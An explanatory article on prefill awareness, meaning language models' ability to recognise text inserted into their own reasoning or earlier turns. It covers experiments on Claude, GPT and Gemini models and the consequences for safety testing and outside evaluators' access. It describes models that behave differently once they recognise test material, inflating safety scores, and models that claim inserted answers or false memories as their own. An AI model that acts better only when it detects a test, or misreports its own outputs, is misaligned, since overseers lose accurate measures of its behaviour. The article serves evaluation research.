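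To find the pattern for a concept, a researcher records the model's internal state on a prompt that contains the concept and subtracts its state on a control prompt. If h is the internal state and s is a chosen strength, then

v = h(prompt with the concept) − h(control prompt)

h → h + s × v

The visible text was the same in both conversations, so the model's answer can't have depended only on whether "bread" suited the question. It also depended on the model's internal state before the word appeared. This is better evidence than a model's explanation of itself, which is often made up.

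It is still weak evidence for anything like human self-awareness. The model may only be comparing the word with what its earlier state made likely. Lindsey warns that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised, and calls the ability highly unreliable. In a related test where models were told that researchers might have planted a "thought", Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time, even under the best settings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that false alarms were close to zero and that another researcher has replicated this detection in an open-weight Qwen model.

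### A benchmark for prefill awareness

Wang and colleagues use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from inserted or edited text. This ability is hard to measure with harmful text, because a model that rejects a planted plan to seize power may be refusing the harmful content without recognizing that someone else wrote it.

They therefore chose trivial subjects. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, that ask for a choice between two things, such as independent or blockbuster games. The researchers kept a question for a model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. They kept 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

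They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice:

| Where the text went | What the researchers inserted | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A few sentences leaning towards one option, cut off mid-sentence | Finished the reasoning and answered |
| Start of the answer | About 25 words in favour of one option, cut off mid-sentence | Continued the answer |
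| Earlier turn | A complete answer choosing one option | Replied to a user who asked for a final choice |

For closed models, the researchers put the reasoning in an imitation thinking block at the start of the visible answer.

To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether it had written all its earlier text itself or someone had inserted part of it. It had to answer at once, without reasoning. To measure resistance, they checked its final choice against the one in the inserted text. A different choice counted as resistance even if the model didn't mention the insertion.

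A model could detect every insertion by disowning everything, so the detection score also counts how well it recognises its own text:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("mine" | the model wrote it) + P("not mine" | someone inserted it)]

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% when the inserted reasoning argued against its usual choice. It never disowned text it had written, so the first probability is 1. It detected about 35% of the insertions, which gives

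½ × (1 + 0.35) = 0.675

or about 67.5%. A model that claimed everything as its own would score 50%. The 67.6% therefore sounds better than it is, since Opus 4.5 missed nearly two thirds of the insertions. Its resistance rate was 48.6%.

### Detection and resistance are different abilities

Opus 4.5 often did one without the other. The table shows its results when the inserted text argued against its usual choice.

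| Where the text went | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

When researchers inserted text at the start of the model's answer, the model usually followed it, even when it could later identify the text as inserted. When they inserted an earlier turn instead, the model more often gave its normal answer and then claimed both answers as its own. In one case, it said its first answer had leaned towards what sounds good socially, although it had never given that answer.

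The style of an insertion mostly affects whether the model recognises it as foreign, while the content mostly affects whether the model goes along with it. When another model reworded the insertion, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose by a factor of 4.7, but the model's resistance hardly changed. When the insertion argued against the model's preference, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 32, and the odds of detection rose by a factor of only 1.7.

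The detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers ask. When they let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, it detected about 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. A plainer question that didn't mention prefill attacks lowered its accuracy. A warning at the start of the conversation raised both detection and resistance, but it also made the model abandon more of its own answers, with the rate rising from 1% to 12% in the earlier-turn condition.

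Some of the detections may come from the imitation thinking block. When Opus 4.5 explained why it thought someone had inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, mostly the visible thinking tag. But the tag can't be the whole cause. In another experiment, Opus 4.5 saw five of its own ordinary answers before it wrote the text to insert. Detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, which still had its tag, and to zero in the other two places.

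### The 88% result and its missing control group

Wang and colleagues asked models a similar question after the test with misbehaving agents. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing 88% of the records, all of which Gemini had written. That seems far better than the 35% on trivial preferences.

But this test has no control group. The researchers would need records in which Opus 4.5 had really misbehaved by itself, and those are hard to get. Without them, nobody knows how often it would disown its own misbehaviour. If it did so 88% of the time there too, its balanced accuracy would be

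½ × (0.12 + 0.88) = 0.50

which is no better than guessing. A model that has learned to think of itself as well behaved might answer in just this way.

A separate experiment gives some reason for this doubt. The researchers repeated the preference test with 331 questions about ethics and topics such as seeking power, this time with controls. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When it objected, it blamed a leading question or its own overthinking, and almost never suggested that someone else had written the text. Serious subject matter evidently doesn't help the model recognise an insertion. However, the agent records were much longer and in another model's style, so they may have given Opus 4.5 better clues.

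### Misleading clues

As controls, Wang and colleagues also used harmless transcripts, some written by the model under test and some by other models. They found from these that models can get the right answer for the wrong reason.

On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label a transcript as their own if the solution worked, which was a misleading clue. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled a successful solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own, and its answer included a claim to remember the whole thinking process. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly every transcript as not its own, including most of its own successful work.

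The other clue came from Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute for running such tests, which had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The tags didn't appear in the transcript viewer, so a researcher could find them only in the raw API requests. Opus 4.5 could read them and sometimes gave them as its reason for disowning a message. Removing the tags changed its results on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

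The results also varied greatly by type of transcript. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the programming transcripts and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. A general ability to recognise one's own writing should carry over better between the two. The models seem to be responding to whatever looks unusual.

### Why this matters for safety tests

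If a model recognises inserted text, it may behave better in the test than it would outside it. Take an invented model that continues misbehaviour 20% of the time when it treats the earlier turns as its own, and 2% of the time when it recognises them as someone else's. If it recognises 60% of the planted records, the test will find a rate of

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%

In real use, the model has written the earlier turns itself, and the rate is 20%. A developer who relied on the test would underestimate the problem by more than half. The error would also grow as models got better at recognising insertions, so scores could keep improving while the real risk stayed the same or rose.

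Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in practice. Across the eight models in the preference benchmark, detection and resistance had almost no correlation (0.08), so recognising an insertion doesn't automatically make a model reject it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering, but when the researchers asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. A model can therefore have the information without mentioning it, and a researcher who looks only for explicit objections will miss this.

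Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses prefill in a safety test measure and control for prefill awareness, and report detection and resistance separately. They want developers to track this awareness before releasing a model, and researchers to look for its causes inside models. For important tests, they advise making the inserted text more realistic and checking the raw API requests for stray tags.

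Their own experiment suggests that the most effective way to make text realistic is to imitate samples of the model's normal output. A developer can do this easily. An outside researcher can imitate a closed model's answers, but usually sees only a summary of its reasoning.

### What outsiders can still test on closed models

Wang and colleagues' choice of models shows what researchers lose when an API rejects prefill. Two of their three ways of inserting text need a model that will continue an unfinished turn. They tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 did this reliably. After they also checked for stable preferences, eight models remained. Claude Opus 4.6, the first Claude model to reject prefill, and GPT-5.2 aren't among them and appear only in the experiments with complete earlier turns.

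Ordinary customers can still experiment with complete turns, so the withdrawal of prefill doesn't prevent the continuation test. But the planted records can't include a closed model's genuine encrypted reasoning. A model that normally reasons before it acts might treat a long record without reasoning as suspicious, which would make the problem of recognition worse.

Researchers who use open-weight models don't need permission and can also change internal states, as Lindsey did. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), for example, describes a test on Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt tells the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its response. The model answers a question, examines its own answer and gives a verdict.

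But open-weight models are a poor substitute for studying this ability. The three in the preference benchmark, from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, detected almost no insertions in the main test. Gemma 3 27B could detect some insertions in absurdly different styles, catching 96% of those in a babyish internet dialect but only 1% of those in all capitals. A researcher who tested only these models would have concluded that prefill awareness hardly existed, even though Claude models already had it. Newer open models may do better, since Li and colleagues found that several could identify an assistant message as their own.

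### Approved researchers and embedded evaluators

Providers can also give selected outsiders more access than customers have. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside teams received early versions of GPT-5 to test for scheming, deception and other risks. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 is a clearer precedent, because the institute's staff planted sabotage, in some cases with reasoning, in the history of an early copy. Approval doesn't always bring this kind of access, though, since Anthropic rejects prefill even from vetted customers.

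Some outside evaluators have begun to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announces that the company has begun to give employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

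The report doesn't mention prefill or any other way of writing the model's turn. METR's staff can probably still write it, since Anthropic kept prefill for its internal auditor and METR is supposed to have similar tools. That is an inference from the general terms, and a written right would be more secure.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

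The terms differ among the four, according to the OpenAI descriptions quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR may sample from saved versions of a model in training and run experiments to bring out misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gets selected models, along with the tools and computing power for independent tests. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, the work closest to Lindsey's. None of the quoted passages mentions writing the model's turn. METR's experiments could easily include it, but OpenAI could read that wording more narrowly.

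According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit's staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and use some of Transluce's own tools and evaluations. The terms don't mention editing the reasoning or using prefill. Staff can find out what a model wrote during a test by reading its reasoning, but reading alone isn't enough to find out whether the answer depended on what it wrote, which is the question Lanham and colleagues asked.

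Even if evaluators can run these experiments, they may not be able to publish the evidence. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI may ask it to remove other confidential information. In its first months at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. It reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Prefill experiments are especially hard to judge without such evidence, since a stray tag or an unnatural phrase in the inserted text can change the result.

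METR and Transluce can at least disclose when such removals affect their conclusions. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so if it asks to write in a model's turn, the public will learn whether OpenAI allowed it.
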